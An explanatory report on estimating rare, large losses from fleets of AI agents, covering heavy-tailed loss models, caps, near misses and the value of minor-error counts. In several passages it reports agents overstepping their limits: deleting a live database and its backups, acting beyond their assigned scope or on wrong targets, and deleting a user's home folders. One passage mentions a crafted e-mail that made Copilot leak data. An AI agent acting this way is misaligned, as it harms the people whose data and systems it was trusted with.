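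A network model in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (Kerriou and Mörters, 2022) has the same ambiguity. Each point on a grid has a random, heavy-tailed reach and sends a link to every other point within it. When the network has an exceptionally large number of links, a few points have sent nearly all of the extra ones, but no point has received more than a tiny share of the total. Likewise, the faulty update is one loss of $20 million when the company groups errors by cause, and up to 20,000 losses of $1,000 when it groups them by customer.

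For some purposes the smaller unit is still useful. Xu and colleagues price insurance by the episode, meaning one customer's task and the actions an agent takes to complete it. They treat failures from a common model update separately, as a systemic layer. With probability r, a common failure changes the expected loss in every episode from its normal value to a higher one. As the number of episodes grows, the variance of the average loss falls towards

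r × (1 − r) × (difference between the two expected losses)²

and no further. If the expected loss is $10 normally and $1,000 during a common failure, and r is 1%, the average loss has a mean of about $20. Its standard deviation never falls below about $98, no matter how many episodes the insurer covers.

Grouping losses by cause leaves fewer events for estimating the tail. A company with 500 recorded losses may have only 300 independent events. Treating all 500 as independent would only make the estimate look more precise than it is.

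### Capped losses

The uncapped estimate is too high when there is a limit on how much one event can cost. Suppose no event can cost the example company more than $10 million, perhaps because no agent can reach assets worth more than that. Any event that would have cost more now costs exactly $10 million.

The company still has a 0.32% chance of at least one such loss in a year. This is above 0.1%, so the single-loss estimate becomes the cap. The year's other losses add about $1.9 million on average, which makes the corrected estimate $11.9 million. A numerical calculation of the full model gives about $12.1 million, roughly half the $23.5 million without a cap.

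When individual losses are capped, a very bad year can require more than one large loss. Kerriou and Mörters prove a "fewest-big-jumps" principle for capped power-law losses with a tail index above 1, in the limit where the cap grows with the number of losses. If the total exceeds its expected value by between k − 1 and k times the cap, then almost certainly exactly k large losses account for the excess, and the rest add up to about their usual total. The probability of such a total involves the chance of one large loss raised to the power k, so it drops sharply with each additional large loss required.

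For the example company, a $20 million year has an excess of about $18 million and requires two large losses. The cap reduces the frequency of such a year from about one in 760 to roughly one in 100,000. A $25 million year requires three large losses, and the cap reduces its frequency from about one in 1,100 to less than one in a million. The single-loss formula wrongly gives both totals a probability of zero, so the company has to consider combinations of losses or simulate the year.

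The effect of a cap depends on how it compares with the uncapped estimate. A $30 million cap would leave the one-in-a-thousand-year loss almost unchanged, since that figure depends on a single loss of about $21.5 million. But the expected shortfall, the average loss in years that exceed that level, would fall from $66.6 million to about $30 million.

With 10,000 events a year, a $10 million cap is far below the uncapped single-loss estimate of $464 million. The cap lowers the one-in-a-thousand-year loss from $664 million to roughly $235 million, about a fifth above the expected annual loss, and it takes several large losses to reach that total. A company that is large relative to its largest possible single loss therefore has bad years much more like those in the light-tailed case.

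### Are all real losses capped?

Every real loss is bounded, if only by the amount of wealth in the world, and no bounded severity distribution is subexponential. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem's limit never applies to an actual company.

The objection is correct about the limit, but it often makes little difference to the estimate. To calculate the example company's one-in-a-thousand-year loss, the Pareto tail has to be realistic up to a little over $20 million. If the true bound is $1 billion, including it changes the result by less than 0.1%. The formula is an approximation over a range of losses, so a bound comfortably above that range has little effect.

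The bound matters when the result depends on losses far beyond the data. The million-event estimate of $30 billion requires a single loss of about $10 billion, and few companies could lose that much. A bound also makes the mean finite, but the mean can then depend heavily on where the bound is. With a = 0.7 and c = $10,000, raising the cap from $10 million to $100 million more than doubles the mean loss, from about $232,000 to $495,000. With a = 1.5, the same change raises it by only 2%. When the tail index is below 1, an analyst needs to know where losses stop to give a useful expected annual loss.

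A cap on one party's loss may also leave the total harm unchanged. In the contracts that Xu and colleagues describe, the insurer pays nothing below a deductible and no more than a fixed limit. This caps the insurer's severity, but the customer bears any loss above the limit and so is still exposed to the far tail.

Insurance that pays a fixed share of every loss, by contrast, leaves the tail index unchanged, so a single loss still dominates the company's worst years. If the tail index is 1.5 and the insurer pays half of each loss, a result from Peters and colleagues for power-law losses implies that the company's chance of exceeding a given high level falls to 0.5^1.5, or 35%, of what it was. Its one-in-a-thousand-year loss halves.

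A cap also has to hold reliably. If one in ten mishaps above $10 million gets past the cap, a tenth of the original tail remains, and annual losses still exceed $23.5 million about once in 10,000 years. The cap also has to apply to the whole event. A limit of $1,000 on each action would not have prevented the faulty update from costing $20 million, because each of its 20,000 errors was within the limit.

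## What counts of minor errors say about serious losses

Minor errors are the easiest for a company to count, but a drop in their number doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of serious loss. The one-in-a-thousand-year loss depends mainly on how often single events exceed a high level. Events below that level affect the estimate only through their expected total, provided that they are independent. If a burst of small errors has one cause, the company should count it as one large loss.

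### Splitting the losses at a threshold

Choose a threshold u well below the annual level of interest, and call losses above u large and the rest small. Let w be the chance that a loss is large. With a Poisson number of events, the chance of a year with j large and k small losses is

e^(−L) L^(j+k)/(j+k)! × (j+k)!/(j! k!) × w^j (1 − w)^k

The first part is the Poisson chance of j + k events. The rest is the chance that exactly j of them are large. The factor (j+k)! cancels, and e^(−L) equals e^(−Lw) × e^(−L(1−w)), so the expression becomes

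[e^(−Lw) (Lw)^j / j!] × [e^(−L(1−w)) (L(1−w))^k / k!]

This is the product of two Poisson probabilities, so the numbers of large and small losses are independent, with means Lw and L(1 − w). The annual loss is the sum of two independent totals, one for the large losses and one for the small ones.

The total for the small losses varies little from year to year. With the example's Pareto severity and a threshold of $10,000, the company has about 35 large and 65 small losses a year. The small losses total $232,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $36,000. They also can't produce an extreme year alone, because reaching $20 million would take at least 2,000 of them, which is practically impossible under a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 65.

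The calculation can therefore replace the small losses with their mean:

P(S > x) ≈ P(total of large losses > x − mean total of small losses)

The single-loss approximation then applies to the large losses. The expected number of losses above x is Lw × P(X > x | X > u), which equals L × P(X > x) wherever the threshold u is set. This is why the formula by Böcker and Klüppelberg needs only the expected number of events and the tail of the severity distribution.

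### Removing and adding losses

The table shows how the example company's one-in-a-thousand-year loss changes when some of its losses disappear or new ones are added.

| Change | Events a year | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $23.5 million |
| Remove every loss below $10,000 | 35 | $23.3 million |
| Add a million errors of $1 each | 1,000,100 | $24.5 million |
| Remove every loss above $1 million | 99.9 | about $3.8 million |

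Removing every loss below $10,000 eliminates 65% of the events but lowers the one-in-a-thousand-year loss by only 1%, because the removed losses average about $3,600. Adding a million errors of $1 each multiplies the number of events by 10,000 but raises the one-in-a-thousand-year loss by only their total cost of $1 million, or about 4%. Removing the losses above $1 million eliminates about one event every ten years and lowers the one-in-a-thousand-year loss by 84%.

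A million more events barely change the single-loss estimate, even though the formula contains the expected number of events, L, because they also change the severity distribution. When 99.99% of events cost $1, the chance that a given event exceeds $10 million is 10,000 times smaller than before, which cancels the increase in L. The count and the severity distribution therefore have to describe the same set of events. An analyst who raised L to a million but kept the severity distribution fitted to the original losses would get about $30 billion instead of $24.5 million. This mistake is easy to make if a company starts logging trivial errors that it used to ignore.

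### When a count of minor errors is informative

The split shows that large and small losses are independent when their rates are known. In practice the company has to estimate the rates. If it knows what share of losses are large, every loss it records, small or large, improves its estimate of how often large ones occur.

In the example, one loss in about 1,015 exceeds $1 million. To estimate the rate of these losses directly with a standard error of 10%, a company would need about 100 of them, or roughly 1,000 years of records. If it already knew the ratio, it could get the same precision in one year by counting all its losses. The case for counting minor errors therefore depends on whether the ratio of serious to minor events is stable.

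The best-known claim that counts of minor errors are a guide to serious losses comes from workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich wrote in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that, of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. *Examining the foundation*, a Safety+Health magazine article on his legacy, calls this his accident triangle or pyramid. According to *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, the triangle represents 550,000 accidents, with 1,666 major or fatal injuries and 48,334 minor ones. That leaves exactly 500,000 accidents without injury, a number so round that it looks more like an estimate than a count.

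Yorio and Moore (2018) explain in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* that safety managers have drawn two conclusions from the triangle. The first is that less severe accidents outnumber more severe ones in a regular proportion. The second is that both kinds have similar causes, so preventing minor accidents also prevents serious ones. Some analysts also use the ratio in reverse. For example, the sand casting study infers 29 minor-injury and 300 no-injury accidents from a single recorded explosion in Chinese foundries.

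Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. According to Safety+Health, the safety specialist Fred Manuele pointed out in 2002 that the original files no longer exist and that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why.

A pyramid in accident records does not show that minor and serious accidents are linked, either. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' accident statistics have roughly this shape. The example company's losses have it too. For each loss above $1 million, the Pareto distribution gives about 27 between $100,000 and $1 million and about 330 between $10,000 and $100,000. These proportions are close to Heinrich's, yet the losses are all independent, and removing the small ones would not prevent the large ones. Testing for a link requires checking whether places with more minor accidents later have more serious ones, or whether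 the two kinds have the same causes.

### Tests in mines and on construction sites

The earlier tests that Yorio and Moore review had mixed results. A study of medication errors by Taxis and colleagues found no fixed ratio, while several studies of other workplaces found a proportional relationship. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal and non-fatal accidents had different causes, but Wright and van der Schaaf found similar causes for minor and severe events on British railways. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites a statistical study by Marshall and colleagues in support of Heinrich.

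Yorio and Moore's own test uses reports from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines have to report certain dangerous events, such as unplanned roof falls, even if nobody is hurt. Yorio and Moore tested whether the number of such events and injuries at a mine in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one fatality in a year.

Each result is an odds ratio, the factor by which one additional event multiplies the odds of a fatal accident in the following year. Ratios in the last column are adjusted for hours worked at the mine and for the other kinds of event.

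| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio by itself | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each kind of event predicts deaths when considered alone. Much of this is due to mine size, since a mine with more working hours has more accidents of every kind. After adjustment for size, the two most common kinds of injury no longer predict deaths, but disabling injuries and events without injury still do.

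Yorio and Moore suggest that the causes of events without injury could explain why these events predict deaths when many actual injuries don't. About 75% of the events without injury were unplanned falls of a mine's roof or face, which could easily have killed someone. A sprained ankle costs working days, but it usually doesn't involve a hazard that could have been fatal.

How injuries are classified also matters. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total working days lost, the pattern looked more like Heinrich's triangle. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 lost days had 2.69 times the odds of a fatality in the next year compared with mines that had none. Mines with 16 lost days or fewer showed no significant difference. But Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several and looking for noticeable differences, so the result is less convincing than if they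 had chosen the groups in advance.

Yorio and Moore find no fixed ratio. They calculate from the unadjusted figures that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury, but this is an error. Odds ratios multiply, so about 25 would be enough (1.08 to the power 25 is roughly 6.8). With the adjusted figures it would take about 16. A ratio that changes this much with the statistical model is not much use for prediction. They conclude that fewer minor events should lead to fewer deaths, but by an unknown proportion. This assumes that the association is causal, which they can't prove from their data.

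Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) reach a more negative conclusion in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. Using monthly records from ten construction companies over 15 years, they found no discernible association between fatalities and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses per 200,000 working hours that need more than first aid. They also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that it took at least 100 months of data to predict a company's future rate reasonably well.

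This study's reported total of 3.26 trillion working hours can't be right for ten companies, because it would require more than 100 million people to work full-time for 15 years. Deaths are also rare, and a study with few of them can easily miss a real association.

The findings of the two studies nevertheless agree more than their conclusions suggest. Most recordable injuries are of the two kinds that did not predict deaths in Yorio and Moore's adjusted results. The recordable injury rate also leaves out events without injury, which did predict deaths. A single total for everything that went wrong can therefore hide the few minor events that are informative.

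The ratio of serious to minor losses can also change over time. Trout and colleagues describe a project in which American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled malpractice claims to develop safer practices. Deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, and patient mortality fell about tenfold. An estimate of deaths in the 1990s based on the total number of claims and the old ratio would have been badly wrong. The improvement also came from studying claims in detail, including the most severe, which a count of minor mistakes would not have allowed.

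### Near misses with a shared cause

A near miss is a minor event that could have been serious if circumstances had been slightly different. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* notes that British railways, German industry and Australian mines analyse near misses to find operator errors and weaknesses in their systems. The argument for doing this requires that near misses and serious events have the same cause and that something else determines which occurs, but it doesn't require a universal ratio between them.

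Suppose an AI agent deletes a database without authorisation and a backup happens to undo the damage. The recorded loss may be a few hundred dollars of staff time. If the backup had failed, the same action could have cost millions. The expected number of serious losses of this kind is

(unauthorised deletions a year) × (chance that the backup fails)

With 20 such deletions a year and a 1% chance that the backup fails, the company should expect a serious loss about once in five years. It would have a 37% chance of going five years without one. In five years it would see about 100 deletions, enough to estimate their rate with a standard error of about 10%. It could estimate the chance of backup failure separately by testing whether its backups can be restored.

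The second factor must be the chance that the backup fails after such a deletion, which may be much higher than in a routine test. At PocketOS, the deletion also removed the backups on the same volume. A company that had tested those backups only while the volume was intact would have overestimated its protection.

To decide whether a minor error qualifies, a company can ask what the same action would have cost without good luck. A payment to the wrong account qualifies if the bank happened to reject it. A password that an agent published by mistake also qualifies if a colleague removed it before anyone used it. A spelling mistake in an e-mail usually doesn't qualify, because no small change in circumstances would make it expensive.

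The size of the actual loss is a poor guide to whether a mistake was a near miss or a minor error. An agent might misplace a decimal point and refund $50 instead of $5. That mistake is a near miss if the agent can issue refunds of any size, but only a minor error if a reliable control limits refunds to $100. The company therefore has to record what the agent was able to do as well as what it did.

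Near misses don't change the threshold argument, because their actual cost is small and adds almost nothing to the total in a bad year. But they help the company estimate the rate of large losses, which it would otherwise have to estimate from very few events.

Insurance claims will rarely contain this information, because nobody has a reason to claim for a mishap that cost nothing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary, anonymised system, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. Such a database would be most useful for estimating large losses if its reports described what could have happened as well as the actual damage.

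### What a clean record proves

A company may have no serious events to count, and it may take this as evidence that its agents are safe. How strong that evidence is depends on the number of runs (tasks that an agent has carried out). If each run has an independent chance r of a serious event, the chance of none in n runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of r for which this chance is 5%. Any higher value would make a clean record even less likely. Solving for r gives approximately

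r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 runs without a serious event, the upper bound on the rate of serious events is about 3 in 100,000 runs. At that rate, another 100 million runs would produce about 3,000 serious events. To lower the bound to one expected event in 100 million runs, the company would need about 300 million runs without a serious event.

Hallowell and colleagues give a similar figure for injuries. After 100,000 working hours without an injury, their upper limit is 7.68 per 200,000 hours, or 3.84 per 100,000. The limit is somewhat higher than 3 because they use a two-sided interval and an approximate formula.

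The true rate could be far below the bound, which is not the most likely rate. We can't tell from a clean record whether the rate is 3 in 100,000 or 3 in a billion, or how large a serious loss would be if one occurred.

The same applies to time without a large loss. Five years without a loss above $1 million give the example company an upper bound of 0.6 such losses a year, about six times the actual rate of about 0.1 under its Pareto severity. The company has a loss above $10 million about once in 317 years, so it would take around 950 years without one for the bound to fall to the actual rate.

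The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. A new model, broader permissions or a different kind of task can change r, and the earlier runs may then be of little use for estimating it. Dependence between runs can also weaken the evidence, since 100,000 test runs that all used the same small set of files might amount to far fewer independent tests.

A drop in minor errors lowers the upper bound on serious events only if the ratio of serious events to minor errors is stable. Suppose the company installs a new model that makes half as many minor errors per run. If serious events also fell by half, the upper bound would be 1.5 in 100,000. But the new model might be better at routine work and still be just as likely to delete the wrong database. The company would have to test directly for how often it does that.

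Testing a specific safeguard is often more practical. About 300 successful restores in a row show, with 95% confidence, that a backup fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. If the company also knows how often its agents delete data without authorisation, it can put a useful bound on serious losses of this kind without waiting for hundreds of millions of runs.

### Incidents per use

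The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's index is the most detailed attempt to measure whether AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use. Trout and colleagues, who present the index in their report, wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven. No single data source provides this for AI, so they compared the growth of an incident index with the growth of a usage index from 2023 to 2025.

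The incident index is the average of four series, each scaled to its value in 2023 where data for that year exist:

- Incidents involving generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database.
- Reports and moderation actions disclosed by OpenAI, including reports of suspected child abuse material.
- Accounts banned by Anthropic and its reports of suspected child abuse material.
- Lawsuits involving generative or frontier AI, of which there were 173 in the three years.

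The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) that AI models processed, and companies' spending on access to models. Company spending has double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumers.

Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose by a factor of 3.77, or roughly 100% a year, and the usage index rose by a factor of 19.26, or roughly 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 value.

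Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. With one series missing, it ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. It rose only when they left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures. They attribute the rise mainly to the large gaps in those disclosures for 2023.

This robustness is only partly reassuring, because all of the combinations share some problems. The incident series mix actual harms with near misses, attempted misuse and unproven legal claims. Public reports of incidents depend on media attention, and companies often have reasons to hide their failures. A provider that gets better at detecting misuse will report more of it. Usage figures can also mislead. For example, newer models can process far more tokens for the same task, which makes usage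 appear to grow faster than the number of tasks.

The only comparison within one provider shows a much smaller decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Part of the 80% decline may also come from comparing incidents with largely unrelated usage.

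They describe their conclusion as directional rather than definitive. Three annual values are too few to establish a statistical trend, and most of the usage data concern consumers rather than companies' agents. They also say that the ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or the distribution of losses.

Even if the 80% decline is accurate, serious losses can still rise, and Trout and colleagues believe they are rising. The simplest reason is that usage grew faster than incidents per use fell. With 19 times as much use, incidents per use would have had to fall by about 95% to keep the number of incidents constant. Because they fell by only 80%, the number nearly quadrupled.

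If the example company's loss events grew at the same rate, from 100 to 377 a year, its one-in-a-thousand-year loss would rise from $23.5 million to about $60 million with the same Pareto severity. If each loss also doubled, it would be about $120 million. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that its agents caused 80% fewer incidents per use.

The mix of incidents can change too. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents in 2023, of which 10 were severe, and 3,770 in 2025. If severe incidents grew in line with usage, there would be about 193 in 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by 80%, while severe incidents per use would have stayed the same. The severe share of all incidents would have risen from 1% to about 5%, but an index that gives every incident the same weight would not show this change.

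## Estimating serious losses for a fleet of AI agents

To estimate what its agents could cost in a bad year, a company needs to know how often serious events happen, how quickly larger losses become rarer (the tail index), and the most that one event can cost. It can estimate the frequency from its own records, but the tail index nearly always has to come from other sources. The maximum loss depends on what the agents can access.

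Suppose the example company has just finished its first year with a fleet of agents. It recorded 100 loss events, three of which cost more than $100,000, and it doesn't know the severity distribution.

### Defining the event and the loss

All losses with the same cause count as one event, however many tasks or customers they affect. The event must also have actually happened, and some entries in public catalogues did not. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents involving AI agents, but only 72 caused harm in the wild. The rest were 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 incidents from AI vendors' own evaluations, and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

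*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, separates actual losses from demonstrations. One actual loss occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database. In a demonstration, researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented any harm to a customer. Such a demonstration can help a company estimate how large a loss could be, but counting it as a loss would inflate the estimated frequency of losses.

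Most losses have no stated dollar amount. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) studied incidents with coding agents and found that 75.1% degraded a system and 31.1% destroyed data, but only 48 incidents caused a direct financial loss. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The analyst has to price the hours of rewriting, any downtime and any lost customers. It is best to set the pricing rules in advance, because a generous or strict choice can move an event across the threshold for a serious loss.

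The company should record the full loss before any insurance payment, because a cyber policy may not cover an agent's own mistakes.

### Threshold and rate

The threshold for a serious event, u, has to be high enough for a power law to hold above it, yet low enough for the company to have seen a few such events. If r events a year exceed u, the expected number above a higher level x is r × (u/x)^a. Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives

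x = u × (r/p)^(1/a)

With three serious losses a year, the one-in-a-hundred-year level (p = 0.01) is a more realistic target than the one-in-a-thousand-year level. With u = $100,000, r = 3 and a = 1.5, the formula gives $100,000 × 300^(2/3), or about $4.5 million. The example's true Pareto severity, which the analyst doesn't know, gives $4.6 million. The two estimates are close partly because the company's three losses above $100,000 that year were near the expected 2.7.

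A threshold of $10,000 would give the analyst about 35 losses and a much more precise rate. But the example's tail is not yet close to a power law at that level, and the same calculation would give only $2.3 million.

The rate is uncertain even if the threshold is right. Three events in a year give a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.8 events a year for the true rate. There is a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more events at the lower rate, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer at the upper rate. Over that range, the one-in-a-hundred-year single loss runs from $1.6 million to $9.2 million.

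If a company has no serious losses in its first year, the 95% upper bound on the rate is also about three a year. In that case, the $4.5 million is an upper bound given the assumed tail index, not a best estimate.

These intervals assume independent events. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. After a session with a problem that the developer objected to, the next session on the same project had a 52% chance of including one, compared with 34% after a session without one. This may be because some projects are harder than others, but clustered problems still make the rate less certain than the interval suggests.

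The rate should also reflect next year's work. If the company triples its number of tasks and the mix stays the same, r rises to 9 and the estimate to $9.3 million. But the mix may well change. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Tools that take actions, rather than only read or reason, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Potentially high-stakes actions grew quickly in some areas, including financial transactions.

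### Tail index and cap

Three losses are almost useless for estimating the tail index, since a Hill estimate from them would have a standard error of about 0.9. The analyst therefore has to use an index estimated from other losses and say which ones. Estimates from individual banks suggest values between 1 and 2, while some estimates from pooled bank data and a commercial cyber database are below 1. An index of 1.5 is a reasonable middle value for the fleet, but it is an assumption.

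The table shows the one-in-a-hundred-year single loss for different rates and tail indices:

| Serious losses a year | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $6.2 million |
| 3 | $1.7 million | $4.5 million | $30 million |
| 8.8 | $3.0 million | $9.2 million | $88 million |

At a tail index of a = 1.5, the estimate varies by a factor of about six because the rate is uncertain. At three serious losses a year, lowering the tail index from 2 to 1 raises the estimate by a factor of 17.

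A cap on the loss from any one event can remove much of this uncertainty. If no event can cost more than $10 million, both figures above that amount fall to $10 million. For this fleet, finding out what the agents can access would narrow the range more than several more years of records.

The cap has to reflect what the agents' credentials allow, because agents don't always stay within their assigned task. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined public reports of coding agents that misused their file access. In 42% of the cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* includes 27 incidents in which agents went beyond their scope and 25 in which they acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, recipient or amount.

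The cap also has to include claims from other people. An agent that can read a customer database could expose the company to lawsuits that cost far more than the database is worth. If the company can't put a credible limit on such claims, it should leave the estimate uncapped.

### The year's total

The $4.5 million is for a single loss, so the analyst still has to add the expected total of the others. Suppose the 97 losses below $100,000 came to $1.1 million. With a tail index of 1.5, losses above $100,000 average $300,000, so three a year add another $0.9 million. The estimate for the whole year is therefore $6.5 million.

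The number of minor errors appears nowhere in this calculation, except through the $1.1 million that they cost.

The annual estimate ranges from $2.9 million to $12.9 million over the 95% interval for the rate. If a is 1, the correction for an infinite mean raises the figure from $30 million to about $33 million. A reliable $10 million cap would lower that to about $13 million.

A useful answer would give the estimate of about $6.5 million and a range of roughly $3 million to $13 million to allow for the uncertain rate. It would also give the estimate of about $33 million that applies if the tail is as heavy as some cyber data suggest and nothing limits the loss.

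### How often agents do things nobody can undo

Better data on irreversible actions would help the analyst judge how many mishaps could become serious. The largest measurement, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that an agent takes through other software. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

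Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't tell real work from tests. The sample is also of single calls, not whole tasks. If a task takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible action.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) placed 115 of 536 MCP tools, or 21.5%, in the least reversible of five classes. The share of agents' actions in that class could be much lower if agents mostly read and edit files. The labels are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with the draft label for only 75 and rated 67 as less reversible.

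The share of mishaps found to cause serious damage varies widely with how a study finds its cases. Tang and colleagues identified 16,118 problems in ordinary coding sessions. About 90.5% only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly after an agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable.

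People are much more likely to publish a report when they have lost something, so the 40% applies only to mishaps bad enough to report. The 0.07% is closer to a rate per problem, but a few labeling errors could change it a lot. An AI model assigned the severity labels, and it matched the experts' labels in only 64% of a test sample. If it wrongly classified one in a thousand of the other problems as hard to reverse, it would produce about 16 false cases, more than the 11 it found.

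None of these figures measures how often serious losses occur. Sending a customer an e-mail is irreversible but usually harmless, and an outage can cost millions even if engineers restore everything.

### Pricing each task

Xu and colleagues try to connect irreversibility with money through what they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of an agent's actions during a task. Their method scores each action as

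irreversibility × (weighted sum of reach, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Reach is how much the action can affect, and attribution is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the loss. The rest of the score is multiplied by irreversibility, which is zero for reading a file, so reading even an important file scores zero. The default irreversibility is 0.1 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.8 for sending a message outside the company, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.

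The method combines the average score with the average score of the worst actions, then converts the result into a probability of failure. The size of the loss depends on the customer's assets, which are assumed to average $2,000 for a customer whose agents mostly look things up and $250,000 for one with financial operations.

In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero. The database change scores 0.62 and brings the probability of failure to 22%, so with $29,200 at stake the expected loss is about $6,450. But the example uses only the worst action for the tail part of the score, whereas the paper's formula uses the worst 20%, which would be two of the ten. With that formula, the probability never rises above about 14%, which is below the 15% threshold for stepping in.

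Xu and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. They compared ways of deciding when to stop or review an agent:

| Control | Share of tasks affected | Average loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step in whenever the agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Step in when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

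The control based on expected savings cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% compared with no control. More accurate insurance prices alone did not reduce it, because they only change who pays for the losses.

The traces are real, but the losses come from scenarios. Xu and colleagues compare these with 31 public cases, ranging from an $812 award against Air Canada to the $2.3 billion cost of the Change Healthcare attack. The model also assumes the benefit of stepping in, multiplying the expected loss by a fixed effect for each type of customer. Xu and colleagues present the results as evidence about which policies work better, not as final insurance rates.

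We can also infer little from the 72% about a company's most extreme years. If a fleet carries out a million tasks a year, the worst 5% are 50,000 tasks, but the one-in-a-thousand-year loss comes from an event that occurs in about one task in a billion. A control could work well across those 50,000 tasks and still fail to prevent that event.

### Comparing controls

The next table compares controls for the example company, now using its known Pareto severity and the one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

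| Control | Expected annual loss | One-in-a-thousand-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 million | $23.5 million |
| Remove every loss below $10,000 | $1.77 million | $23.3 million |
| Halve all events | $1.00 million | $14.6 million |
| Prevent half of the losses above $1 million | $1.85 million | $15.4 million |
| Cap each event at $10 million | $1.94 million | about $12.1 million |
| Cap each event at $1 million | $1.80 million | about $4.4 million |

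Halving the number of events lowers the one-in-a-thousand-year loss by only 38%, because the single-loss estimate grows with the number of events to the power 2/3. To halve that loss this way, the company would have to prevent almost two thirds of its events. Preventing half of the losses above $1 million lowers it nearly as much as halving all events, but stops only about one event every 20 years.

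A cap of $1 million per event cuts the extreme loss by about 80% but the expected annual loss by only 10%. A company that judged its controls by average cost would probably choose to halve all events rather than pay for the cap.

Narrow permissions are the most direct way to cap the size of a loss. An agent that can reach only one customer's records can't delete everyone's. A spending limit similarly caps losses from payments, provided it covers the combined spending of all agents that could make the same mistake.

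Backups reduce the number of large losses but not their maximum size. If they reliably undid nine out of ten large losses, the example company's single-loss estimate would fall from $21.5 million to $4.6 million. But if four in ten large losses came from payments, leaked data or messages, which backups can't undo, even perfect backups would lower the estimate only to $11.7 million.

Waghmare and Sufi set out three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must exist in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Their tests show that restoring an old copy of a file can erase work someone did after the agent's mistake.

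Recovery tools for agents have a poor public record. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 reports of people using such tools in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure. Rolling back the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15 reports. None of the 38 working systems in the study could reverse an agent's effects on outside systems.

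Most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, where people write when something breaks, so these figures are not failure rates. The reports also concern tools built into agent software, and a separate company backup may be more reliable. Still, the figures are a good reason to test a 90% success rate before assuming it.

Human approval can fail too. Hapuarachchi describes a user who clicked "allow always" for a stuck installation and then watched the agent delete their home folders. Of 22 reports involving human approval, seven ended in full recovery and nine in failure.

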